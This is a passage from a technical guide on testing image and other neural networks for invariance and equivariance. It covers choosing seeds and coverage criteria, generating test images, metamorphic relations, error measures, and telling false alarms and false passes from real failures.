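A network can memorise its training images, so a seed from the training data tests memorisation as much as invariance. Seeds should therefore come only from the test subset, which developers keep separate from the training data.

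Separating test seeds from training data matters more when developers use augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. Developers who want rotation invariance, for example, often train on rotated copies. If a test seed was among the originals, the network may have seen almost the same transformed input in training, with the correct label. Training on rotated images is legitimate as long as none of them are made from test seeds.

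When the data come from video, a random split can put nearly identical frames in the training and test subsets, even if no file appears in both. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used footage from a rover at NASA's Ames research centre in which many images were consecutive frames that looked nearly the same. Splitting by journey, or by day and place, avoids this problem. Simulated transformations, such as snow, need a further precaution. If the same program generated the snow in the training copies and the test images, the network may have learned to ignore that program's white dots, so the tester should use another program or real snow.

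Developers also need new seeds for the next round of testing once they have retrained the network on the failures that a suite uncovered, because those images are now training data.

### Covering pairs of conditions

The number of equivalence classes grows quickly as the tester divides the seeds by more attributes. Dividing them by weather (clear, rain or fog), distance (near, middle or far) and position in the frame (left, centre or right) gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 classes, some of which may have no images.

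*Pairwise coverage* requires only that every value of each attribute occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. The three pairs of attributes here (weather and distance, weather and position, distance and position) each have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 27 in total. Each test case covers three of them. For example, a case with fog and a near pedestrian on the right covers "fog and near", "fog and right" and "near and right". At least 27 / 3 = 9 cases are therefore necessary, and nine are enough if the tester arranges them as in this table, where each cell gives the position.

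| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Left | Centre | Right |
| Rain | Centre | Right | Left |
| Fog | Right | Left | Centre |

The nine cells pair every kind of weather (rows) with every distance (columns). Left, centre and right each appear once in every row and column, so each position is also paired with every kind of weather and every distance.

The saving grows with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen cases cover every pair of values. Each case should be a folder of several images, for the same reason that one image can't represent an equivalence class. Running a network takes little effort compared with finding labelled images, so the tester can try every chosen angle on every seed instead of treating the angle as another attribute and testing only some of its combinations.

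Pairwise coverage catches a failure that depends on one condition or on two together. If the classifier fails for pedestrians on the right in fog, the cell for fog and near will probably reveal it. If it fails only for distant pedestrians on the right in fog, none of the nine cases will reveal it, because the only distant pedestrian in fog in the table is at the centre. Covering every combination of the three attributes would take all 27 cases. Sahu and Carlan use k-projection coverage, which generalizes this idea to combinations of k attributes. A program can list the missing combinations and propose what to collect, but people have to filter out unhelpful proposals, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

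### Covering the operational design domain

Rain and fog can be divided into a few categories, but speed, altitude and distance are continuous, so tests cannot include every value. Regulators still want evidence that tests cover the whole operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to be both complete and representative. Data are complete if every relevant combination of conditions occurs in them, however rarely, and representative if the conditions occur in the proportions expected in use.

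Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for checking whether a dataset is complete. They merge related parameters where possible, identify which parameters depend on each other, exclude combinations that cannot occur or pose no danger, and divide what remains into bins. The data are complete when every combination of bins contains at least one data point.

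Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time until the closest approach into 60. The fifth input, the previous advice, has 9 possible values, so there are 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They reduce the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each, which leaves 192,000.

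Physical limits rule out more combinations. An aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With 6 seconds left, only an aircraft within 100 + 6 × 53 ≈ 420 feet vertically can come that close, so the procedure excludes larger gaps. It also excludes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, and Stefani and colleagues checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data against them. The data covered only 2,001, or 2.62%. They had covered 6,455 of the original 192,000, so more than two thirds of the combinations in the data were among those excluded. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had been run for another purpose, but the result shows that a large dataset can still miss most of the relevant combinations.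 The procedure also lists the missing combinations, so engineers know which simulations to run next.

The exclusions matter as much as the percentage. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed limits any claim to encounters with aircraft in level flight. The previous advice is an input to the network, and merging its nine values could hide a fault that only one of them triggers, even in a "covered" bin. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the network doesn't direct one back towards the other, and a test should look for that kind of mistake. A covered bin shows that somebody ran a scenario there but, as Stefani and colleagues stress, not that the network behaved correctly.

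For representativeness, a companion paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compares the data with a target distribution for each parameter. The target should come from real operations if such data exist, otherwise from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. The paper uses two measures of the mismatch. If P is the target share of a bin and Q its share of the data, they are

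Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

Cramér's V = √( Σ (Q − P)² / P ).

Suppose 80% of driving happens by day and 20% at night, but a dataset contains 95% day and 5% night images. The dataset is complete for these two conditions, since both occur. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.14, and V is 0.375. On the paper's scales, the divergence is "good" and V is "poor". The scales are rules of thumb, not limits set by EASA, so an engineer has to justify the choice of measure. The chi-squared test was useless here because, with nearly two million rows, even tiny deviations are statistically significant. It rejected even data that followed the target almost perfectly.

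The collision-avoidance data show that the two properties can differ widely. For relative altitude, 89.65% of the bins contained data, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread across 2,800 feet in both directions. The divergence was 1.04, a clear failure, but the published V was 0.17, or "good". Those two values can't both follow from the formulas above, since a V of 0.17 would keep the divergence below about 0.4. Most of the published values are consistent if V was also divided by the square root of the number of bins minus one, which is about 10 here. Undoing that division gives a V of about 1.7 for altitude, so both measures would indicate that the data are unrepresentative.

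Stefani and colleagues want one dataset to be first representative and then complete, with both properties checked again whenever someone adds data. This is hard when dangerous conditions are rare, because filling every bin evenly puts as many emergencies as routine flights into the data, which makes it unrepresentative. It is simpler to keep two test sets, a representative one to estimate how often the network fails and a complete one, with many rare and risky combinations, to find where it fails.

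### Choosing by signals from the network

The methods so far use descriptions of the input. A tester can also run the network on the candidate images and use its outputs or internal values to decide which to test first. This is *test prioritisation*, and it helps most when each test takes a lot of time or computation, or when someone has to label or inspect the results.

The simplest method is to choose images the classifier is uncertain about, those with scores near 0.5. A classifier usually computes an unbounded number and squashes it into a score between 0 and 1, so the same change in that number moves a score near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. If rotation lowers the number by 0.3, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.43, which breaks the tolerance of 0.05, while a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.987. But the most dangerous violation is a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.99 to 0.10 after a small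 rotation, and ranking by uncertainty puts that image last.

Selection by diversity favours images whose internal representations in the network are far apart, which avoids filling the test set with frames of the same man at the same crossing. However, it can also select many kinds of image that the requirement doesn't cover.

Selection by requirement should therefore come first. The tester finds the images that meet the precondition, divides them by the conditions that matter, and only then uses uncertainty or diversity to choose within each group. The opposite order tends to select tests that don't address the requirement. In experiments with handwritten digits, two generators that did not target stated preconditions, such as "the digit is a 7 and is very thick", seldom met them. One applied rotation, blur, brightness changes and shifts to existing images, and the other, DeepHyperion, explored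 its own set of digit features. Neither was designed for this task, so the results are only weak evidence about their general quality.

Testers have less reason to prioritise images when they test invariance than when they test accuracy. Accuracy tests need labels, so testers rank the images and label only the most promising ones. A rotation test doesn't need those labels, so once the tester knows which images meet the precondition, running all of them may take less work than ranking them.

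### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure *structural coverage*, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, because a line that no test has executed could contain any fault. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, applied this idea to neural networks by measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later variants. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others apply to whole layers. The rationale is that neuron states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs.

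Bollig's three-neuron network shows that tests can satisfy the basic criterion and still miss a large violation. The single input (3, 2) gives u1 = 1.39, u2 = 1.96 and u3 = 1.03, so all three neurons are active and this one test achieves 100% neuron coverage. But if the swap requirement, with its tolerance of 0.05, covered all numbers from 1 to 100, the network would violate it by more than 7, because it returns 106.95 for (100, 1) and 99.79 for (1, 100).

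A stricter criterion, which requires tests to cover every on-off pattern of the neurons, does better on this network. Inputs from 1 to 100 can produce three patterns. The pair (3, 2) and (2, 3) produces two of them, and the third, with u2 off, occurs in the input that causes the violation. To cover the third, a tester would have to try an input such as (100, 1), and would find the fault by also running its swapped copy. This supports structural coverage, but covering every pattern doesn't scale, because a thousand ReLU units have up to 2^1000 patterns. The boundary-value method leads to the same test here, since 100 and 1 are the ends of the range, and it requires no knowledge of the network's interior.

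Newer criteria also have problems. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, is based on the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs, which measures how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. Its developers reported strong experimental results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks two properties any coverage measure should have: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not affect it. A measure based on variance can break the first rule. If one neuron's outputs for two tests are 0 and 10, their variance is 25. A third test with output 5 lowers the variance to 16.7, even though the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did.

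Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. To show that a criterion works, researchers must take several test suites whose true order of quality they already know and check whether the criterion ranks them the same way. If that order is doubtful, a high correlation with it is weak evidence for the criterion. The same problem affects other coverage criteria that developers validate this way.

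With language models, computing resources also become a problem, because some neuron coverage criteria require the tester to store or compare values for every neuron across the whole training set. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts the criteria by what they count and how much memory and computation they need before choosing which to evaluate.

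The strongest objection to using neuron coverage for an invariance requirement is that it doesn't show which of the required conditions were tested. A safety assessor can't tell from a coverage of 85% whether anyone tested pedestrians in fog, and an input that activates a new neuron may differ from the others in a way that no requirement mentions. Neuron coverage can still help a tester look for unusual inputs, and Sahu and Carlan use it this way, as one of several methods for finding missing combinations of features. The tester still needs a table of conditions taken from the requirement.

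### When the dataset holds too few matching images

After filtering by precondition, a tester may find only three images of distant pedestrians in the middle of the frame in fog. The best remedy is to collect more. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes data collection as a planning problem in which the team chooses routes that fill the most gaps in the fewest kilometres. When conditions are too dangerous or too rare to record on the road, the team can use a simulator, which gives exact control over the scene but may produce unrealistic images, or a generative model, which produces realistic images but gives less control. If none of these works, the team should narrow the requirement to the conditions it can test.

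RBT4DNN is a method for the generative route. It starts from if-then-shall requirements written with terms from a fixed glossary. One of them reads: if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate. The method has four steps:

1. Software labels every image in the dataset with the glossary terms that apply to it. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, it reads the positions of vehicles and lights from a map of the objects in the scene. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about pictures says whether the image contains, say, eyeglasses or feathers.
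2. A filter keeps the images whose labels meet the precondition.
3. The tester fine-tunes an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on the filtered images. Each precondition gets its own small add-on to the generator, which takes between 50 and 85 minutes to train on one graphics card.
4. The generator produces new images, the network under test processes them, and a program checks whether each output meets the postcondition.

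RBT4DNN defines 23 requirements for four datasets: six for the handwritten digits of MNIST, six for the portraits of CelebA-HQ, seven for simulated driving scenes and four for animals in ImageNet. The driving requirements come from Virginia's traffic code. The digit and portrait requirements are close to invariances. A network that detects eyeglasses should still detect them if the wearer has black hair, wavy hair or a hat, and a digit reader should recognise a 6 that leans far to the right. For these requirements, RBT4DNN deliberately uses combinations of features that occur in less than 1% of the dataset. It checks each generated image against a label that the precondition implies, whereas a paired test compares an image with a transformed copy.

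Across the 19 requirements for the first three datasets, 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions, according to separate classifiers. The share was about 95% for portraits and 82% for driving scenes. Compared with giving the original generator a description of the desired image, fine-tuning reduced the statistical distance between generated and real images, a measure of realism, by an average of 75% for digits and driving scenes. For portraits with automatic labels, the reduction was only 1.3%, probably because the generator had already been trained on many faces.

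The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. On ImageNet, three networks with more than 85% accuracy passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. These tests are easier than ordinary classification because any bird species counts as a correct label for a bird. Even so, the networks made some of the same mistakes with insects. A typical mistake was labeling a moth on a daisy as a daisy. Whether that is a fault depends on how the developer wants the network to label a picture that contains both.

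### Generated images that do not meet the precondition

If a generated image doesn't meet a requirement's precondition, the network's output on it can't violate the requirement, so a reported failure is a false alarm. RBT4DNN examined this risk by having several people inspect 30 failed tests in each of the ten cases where fewer than 90% of tests had passed. All the images looked realistic. RBT4DNN estimates false-positive rates below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests, so the share of failures that are false alarms could be higher.

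One requirement for a driving network was that it accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 meters in front. The false-positive rate was 11.3%. All 30 of the failures inspected were false alarms, because each image showed a vehicle within 10 meters. The filtered images used to train the generator had included cars 16 to 25 meters ahead, and the generator had evidently not learned to distinguish 10 meters from 16. After the developers removed those images and retrained the generator, one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm. The requirement is among the 17 with failures, although nobody found a genuine violation of it.

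A failed test can also reveal a badly written requirement. The network often did not slow down for red lights, but in the failed images, the red light for its lane was far down the road. Adding "within 25 meters" to the requirement would express what its writers probably meant.

False passes are harder to notice because people inspect failures and rarely look at successes. If the generator leaves out the fog, the network passes on an easy image and the tester counts the result as evidence about fog. The tester should therefore inspect a sample of passed tests too. If the generator learned from the network's own training images, its images are less independent of the training data than new photographs. The tester should at least fine-tune the generator on data that the network has not seen.

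### Editing one feature at a time

*SeFaR*, a follow-up to RBT4DNN, comes closer to a true invariance test. It starts with images on which the network already meets the requirement and uses an image-editing model to change one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the car in front. If the edited image still meets the precondition, the network should still meet the requirement. When the network fails, a second model compares the original and edited images and describes what changed, which can reveal features that nobody had listed. Testers then repeat the process with narrower features, such as "green" instead of "colour".

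Mozumder and colleagues used 100 seed images per requirement and edited each one ten times for every feature. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition, and 16.3% of the tests failed. The 16.3% is too high as a general estimate because it excludes most combinations of requirement and feature that had no failures in the first round.

The network was required not to accelerate towards a vehicle in front. Turning that vehicle green made the network fail in 39.7% of tests, and turning it blue made it fail in 11.3%. Because the network learned from simulator images, some failures may be reactions to traces of the editing rather than to the colour. The same editing model produced both colours, so traces common to both can explain failures in at most 11.3% of tests. Having the editing model repaint the car in its original colour would be a useful control.

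The results also bear on pairwise testing. For the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic-light pole 26.7%, and changing both 51.3%. If the two changes acted independently, 1 − (0.709 × 0.733) = 48% of tests would fail, so combining them adds little beyond their separate effects, although Mozumder and colleagues read the result as amplification. A green truck caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than the colour green did across all edited vehicles. Pairs are not always worse than single changes, but they are worth testing because their effects are hard to predict from those of single changes.

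The precondition check is imperfect here too. When Mozumder and colleagues changed the density of trees in scenes with a green light, 71.4% of the images passed the check, the lowest share for any edit. They inspected the images, found that the edits had preserved the scene, and concluded that their classifier was too strict. They also noticed that the green light was not always clearly visible in the seed images. Such seeds should be excluded from a test of the green-light requirement, even if the editing model preserves them faithfully.

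## Building and running a paired test

Each test case is a metamorphic test, in which the tester runs the network on a seed and on its transformed copy and compares the two outputs. The code for this takes only a few lines. Most of the work is making sure that a difference between the outputs comes from the network and not from how the tester transformed the seed or ran the program.

### Metamorphic relations

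The tester compares the outputs using a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a given way. For the pedestrian classifier, the scores for a picture and the same picture turned by 2 degrees must differ by at most 0.05. Software testers call the seed input the "source test case" and the transformed input the "follow-up test case". *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that metamorphic testing is the only new testing method that an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has added in two decades.

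Invariance and equivariance fix the second output to within the tolerance. Looser relations are useful when an engineer knows the direction of a change but not its size. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses rules that a prediction may not fall by more than a tolerance when the tester alters a patient's record, for example by adding ten years to the age. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that finds lesions in a medical image. If the tester adds an independent region to the image, the program must still find every lesion it found before, but it may find more.

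For some relations, the tester needs the first output to build the second input. In an example from Li, Liu and colleagues' review, the tester searches the web for some keywords, picks a domain that occurs in the results, such as .au, and repeats the search within that domain. Similarly, someone testing a pedestrian detector could blank out everything far from the detected box and check that the detector finds the same box again.

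Testers can also chain relations, for instance by rotating a picture and then darkening it. The review reports that chained relations normally find faults with less effort than separate ones. But after a failure, the tester has to run the rotation and the darkening separately to find out which one caused it.

### The procedure, with two examples

An invariance test that compares labels looks like this:

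```
for each seed x:
    first = label(F(x))
    for each angle a:
        second = label(F(rotate(x, a)))
        if second differs from first:
            record a failure: x, a, both outputs
```

Suppose the classifier labels an image "pedestrian" when the score is at least 0.5. The seed scores 0.83, the copy turned by 2 degrees scores 0.79 and the copy turned by 3 degrees scores 0.46. The seed and the 2-degree copy pass the test because both are labelled "pedestrian". The 3-degree copy loses that label, so its pair with the seed fails.

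In an equivariance test, the program has to work out the expected output before it can compare anything. For a detector that returns the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, the test is:

```
for each seed x:
    first = F(x)
    for each offset d:
        expected = first + (d, 0, d, 0)
        second = F(shift_right(x, d))
        error = largest absolute difference
                between second and expected
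        if error > tolerance:
            record a failure: x, d, both outputs
```

A shift of ten pixels should turn the box (40, 60, 80, 160) into (50, 60, 90, 160). Suppose the detector returns (51, 60, 88, 161). The four differences are 1, 0, 2 and 1, so the error, measured as the largest difference, is 2 pixels. The test passes with a tolerance of 3 pixels and fails with a tolerance of 1.

Real detectors return several boxes in no fixed order, so the program must first match each expected box with the observed box that overlaps it most. Any unmatched box is a failure. The tester should also leave out seed images in which the shift would push the pedestrian out of the frame, because the detector would then be right to return no box.

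If the seeds have labels, the tester can also count correct answers. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing classifiers, scores each test by the share of inputs on which the network remains correct after the transformation. This score is also lowered by mistakes the network made before the transformation. If a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and rotation makes it wrong on 5 of those, it scores 85%, although it may have kept the same answer on 95%.

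### Absolute and relative error

The equivariance error has an absolute and a relative version:

absolute error = ‖F(g(x)) − g'(F(x))‖

relative error = ‖F(g(x)) − g'(F(x))‖ / ‖g'(F(x))‖

where the double bars measure the size of a list of numbers. The moving average that used zero at the edge, which gave (3, 5, 4) instead of (2, 5, 6), had an error of 2 when measured by the largest difference. The Euclidean length of the differences is √(1 + 0 + 4) = 2.24. The expected output has length √(4 + 25 + 36) = 8.06, so the relative error is 2.24 / 8.06 = 0.28, or 28%. Some papers square the length, which would give 5 for the same outputs, so a tolerance is meaningless unless the requirement also states the formula.

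Absolute error suits a requirement in physical units, such as pixels or degrees of steering. Relative error suits outputs whose size varies widely between inputs, but it becomes unstable near zero. If a steering network returns 0.2 degrees instead of 0.1, the relative error is 100%, although no passenger would notice the difference. Many programs therefore combine the two and allow an error of a + r × (size of the output), where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one.

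The tester also has to decide how to combine the errors from many pairs. The largest error suits a requirement that covers every input, while an average can hide a few bad failures. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses the error as the percentage of the network's total loss (the quantity that training reduces) that results from imperfect symmetry. On three molecular tasks, this percentage fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps in networks that had to learn the symmetry from data. A developer can use it to judge whether better symmetry would noticeably improve the network, but because it is an average, it can be small even when the error on one molecule is large.

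### Labels, scores or internal features

Comparing labels is simplest and needs no numerical tolerance, but it can miss large changes in the score and exaggerate small ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a rotation that lowers the "pedestrian" score from 0.97 to 0.61 leaves the label unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label. Comparing scores detects the first change and shows that the second is small. The choice also depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. If a car brakes whenever the label is "pedestrian", the second change affects braking, so a label test is appropriate. If the car's tracking software uses the score itself, comparing scores is better.

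To find out why a test failed, a developer can also compare *internal features*, the numbers that a hidden layer passes to the next one. This can reveal the layer at which the symmetry breaks. But nobody has specified g' for a hidden layer. When the picture turns by a quarter-turn, the layer's numbers may move to new positions, mix with each other, or both. In *steerable* networks, which guarantee equivariance by design, they often do both.

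### Measuring hidden layers without a prescribed transformation

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) proposes two measures that work without g'. It compares them with the local equivariance error (LEE), an earlier measure that applies a very small transformation and divides the mismatch by the size of the features. In practice, LEE assumes that the features either stay the same or rotate spatially with the picture.

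The first of the new measures is normalised mutual information (NMI). If a layer is equivariant, the features of a picture determine the features of its rotated copy, and vice versa, because a rotation can be undone. NMI is 2I / (H₁ + H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the amounts of information in the two sets of features and I is the amount they share. It equals 1 exactly when each set determines the other, so a value below 1 rules out equivariance.

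Schlesinger and colleagues computed NMI for two standard image filters on all 65,536 two-colour images of 4 × 4 pixels. The Laplacian, which treats horizontal and vertical directions alike, had an NMI of 1 at every quarter-turn. Sobel-X, which responds to brightness changes from left to right, had an NMI of 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees but 1 at 180 degrees, because a half-turn only reverses the sign of its output. Comparing outputs without allowing for that sign change would have given a large error at 180 degrees.

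An NMI of 1 doesn't prove equivariance under any particular g'. A layer that never gives two pictures the same features always has an NMI of 1, for the same reason that an equivariance requirement excludes nothing if g' is left unspecified. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this with a control that paired each picture with the rotated copy of a different one. With no filter, the shuffled pairs shared 16 bits of information, the same as the true pairs. Real networks have continuous features, which almost never coincide for different pictures, so NMI can't distinguish equivariant networks from others.

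For real networks, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Suppose a layer represents three pictures as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and their rotated copies as (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Every list of features has changed, but multiplying the first two lists entry by entry and adding the results still gives 0, and each of the other two pairs still gives −1. CKA is 1 when all such similarities agree up to a common scale. They agree whenever g' rotates or reflects the space of features, so the tester doesn't need to know which rotation or reflection it is.

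The table gives the results for four networks that process sets of points in the plane. Zero would mean perfect equivariance in both columns.

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

LEE ranks the provably equivariant network last because its features turn in a way that LEE does not account for. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's output is almost constant. This output is over 700 times less sensitive to changes in the input than the other networks' outputs, so rotation, like any other change, hardly affects it.

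CKA can miss a loss of equivariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues thinned out the features of a steerable network, the relative equivariance error, measured with the correct g', rose from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring the features before thinning them brought it back to 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because the damage changed every feature slightly and left the similarities almost intact. CKA also drops almost to chance level if a layer scrambles its features without losing any information. CKA is useful for finding the layer where a symmetry breaks, but the equivariance error, measured with the g' that a requirement names, should decide whether the network meets that requirement.

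### Nine rotations of a steerable network

In *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs*, Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh (2026) ran a paired test on a network that recognises furniture and other household objects from a 33 × 33 × 33 grid. The network's design guarantees that rotating the object leaves the output unchanged. They applied nine rotations to each of the 908 test objects, turning it by 90, 180 and 270 degrees about each of the grid's three axes, and averaged the Euclidean distance between the outputs before and after rotation. They report an average distance of 3.41 × 10⁻⁵.

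These nine rotations work well for testing the code because each one moves every cell exactly onto another cell, without interpolation. They don't cover a 45-degree turn, for which the grid can only approximate the rotated object. The average can also mask exceptions, since one of the 9 × 908 = 8,172 pairs could differ by 0.28 if all the others matched perfectly.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the figure uses the nine rotations above or random ones, and about whether the outputs are unbounded scores or class probabilities. A tester needs to know both to reproduce the figure or set a tolerance from it. The network also gets only 86% of the test objects right, so the outputs are often wrong in the same way before and after the rotation.

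### False alarms

A paired test can fail even when the network meets its requirement, often because of *interpolation*. When software rotates an image by 2 degrees, most pixels fall between grid positions, so the software has to average neighbouring values, which blurs the image slightly. A camera tilted by 2 degrees would record a sharp image.

Schlesinger and colleagues measured this effect by comparing raw pixels with their rotated copies, without any network. On a grid of 29 × 29 pixels, 1 − CKA was zero at the four quarter-turns and about 0.00012 in between. With the network included, the value in between was about three times as large. Both values disappeared on a grid of 113 × 113. An error that vanishes at quarter-turns and shrinks at higher resolution suggests interpolation. Because CKA is barely sensitive to interpolation, a tester should repeat the comparison with the measure used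 in the requirement. A simple control is to turn the picture by 2 degrees and then back, which blurs it twice but leaves the pedestrian upright. If this changes the score as much as the real test did, blur probably caused the change in the real test.

Empty corners have a similar effect. Rotating a 1,280 × 720 pixel picture by 3 degrees leaves wedges up to 33 pixels deep along its top and bottom edges. Software usually fills these wedges with black, whereas a tilted camera would record more of the scene. Cropping the seed and the transformed input to the same central area removes these failures.

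*Padding* is a border of zeros that the network adds around its inputs or features. *Practical Notes on Steerable Dense Convolution*, from the documentation of the steerable-network library escnn, warns that padding can let a network detect the vertical and horizontal axes. The error is then concentrated near the border, which shows up on a map of the error at each position. Because padding is part of the network, this error is a false alarm only if the test is meant to check the layers in isolation. The network has violated its requirement if padding makes the classifier miss a pedestrian at the edge of the frame.

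Layers that skip pixels can also break a symmetry. In a row of four pixels, a layer that takes every second pixel uses 1 and 3, but after a half-turn it uses the original pixels 4 and 2. In a row of five, it uses 1, 3 and 5 both times. The documentation therefore recommends images with an odd number of pixels per side for filters of odd size that move two pixels at a time. Non-overlapping windows of two pixels need an even number, since a row of five leaves one pixel unused at one end. Adding or removing one row and one column will show whether this is what breaks the symmetry.

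Rounding can make outputs differ even when they are mathematically equal. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A transformation that reorders the inputs changes the order of such additions. To identify rounding error, the tester repeats the run at higher precision, which shrinks rounding error by several orders of magnitude but leaves a real asymmetry the same size.

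*Random layers* are the easiest cause to find. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so two runs on the same picture give different outputs unless the tester puts the network into evaluation mode. Normalisation layers in training mode have a similar effect, because their output depends on the other pictures in the batch. Some networks are random by design, such as the one by Keripale and colleagues, which draws its weights at random when it estimates its own uncertainty. In such a network, the tester should use the same draw for both runs.

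### False passes

The untrained network in the table above shows that a nearly constant output, like that of a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian", can top a ranking. Testers can detect this by checking how much the output varies between seeds. If the score for "pedestrian" lies between 0.50 and 0.52 for every picture, a change of less than 0.05 under rotation isn't evidence of invariance. The shuffled control, which pairs each seed with the rotated copy of a different seed, also detects the problem. Many of these pairs should fail. If nearly all of them pass, the test can't distinguish a stable network from an unresponsive one.

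A programming slip can produce the same result. If the program rotates a copy of the picture but then runs the network on the original, every error is zero. The tester should check that the transformed input differs from the seed and look at a few examples. Preprocessing can also undo the transformation. Brightening a picture has no effect if the next step adjusts every picture to the same average brightness. That is a legitimate pass if the deployed system contains the same step, so the tester should run the system's own preprocessing, not a separate version written for the test.

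A transformation that changes the true answer causes both kinds of error. When the printed 6 becomes a 9, a perfect digit reader fails, and a reader that calls both 6 passes. Such failures usually cluster in one class or setting, and a person who looks at ten of them will see the problem. For cases that are harder to see, Christie and Aston (2022) offer a statistical test of whether the data have the assumed symmetry. The test can be run before training a network, and it also covers transformations that have no inverse. It can't replace inspection, because a symmetry may hold for most of the data and fail for a rare class.

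### Checking the test itself

Before trusting any result, the tester should run the test on cases with a known outcome. The simplest is the *identity transformation*, a rotation by 0 degrees or a shift by 0 pixels, which should give zero error apart from rounding error. The picture should pass through the same code as any other transformed input, including any saving and reloading. If the program saves the rotated pictures as JPEG files but not the originals, the identity test will reveal the effect of the compression.

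Next, the tester replaces the network with a simple function known to be equivariant. For the box test, this function can find the brightest pixel and draw a box of fixed size around it. As long as that pixel stays in the frame, a shift of ten pixels should give an error of 0. An error of 20 would mean that the test moved the expected box left instead of right.

The third check runs the same test on a deliberately broken function. A detector that always returns the same box must fail with an error of exactly 10. For quarter-turns, the Laplacian and Sobel-X filters make a convenient pair, since the Laplacian should pass and Sobel-X should fail.

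To measure how many faults a set of relations can detect, researchers make many copies of a program, deliberately put one small fault into each and count how many copies fail the tests. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which existing sets of relations detected only 14.8% of 709 such faults in classifiers. These were programming faults of many kinds, and a rotation test would not be expected to detect most of them. Still, the result suggests that passing a set of paired tests should not be treated as a general check of the software.

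### The tests in software libraries

Libraries for equivariant networks contain ready-made paired tests. One such library, e3nn, is for networks that process points in three-dimensional space, such as the atoms of a molecule. e3nn's *Equivariance Testing* explains that its main function runs the network on randomly transformed inputs, applies the corresponding transformation to the outputs for the original inputs, and returns the largest absolute difference between the two sets of outputs. A second function, assert_equivariant, stops with an error message if the difference is too large. It tests rotations with and without a reflection through the origin and, where the inputs are positions, with and without a shift. By default, it draws one random rotation for each combination.

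e3nn's source code sets the tolerance at 0.001 in single precision and 10⁻⁹ in double precision. The errors in the guide's examples, which are consistent with single precision, lie between about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, more than a thousand times smaller than the single-precision tolerance. An equivariance error of 0.0005 would pass in single precision and fail in double precision, which is a good reason to run both. The tolerance is also purely absolute, so a network whose outputs all lie between −0.0005 and 0.0005 passes in single precision whatever it computes.

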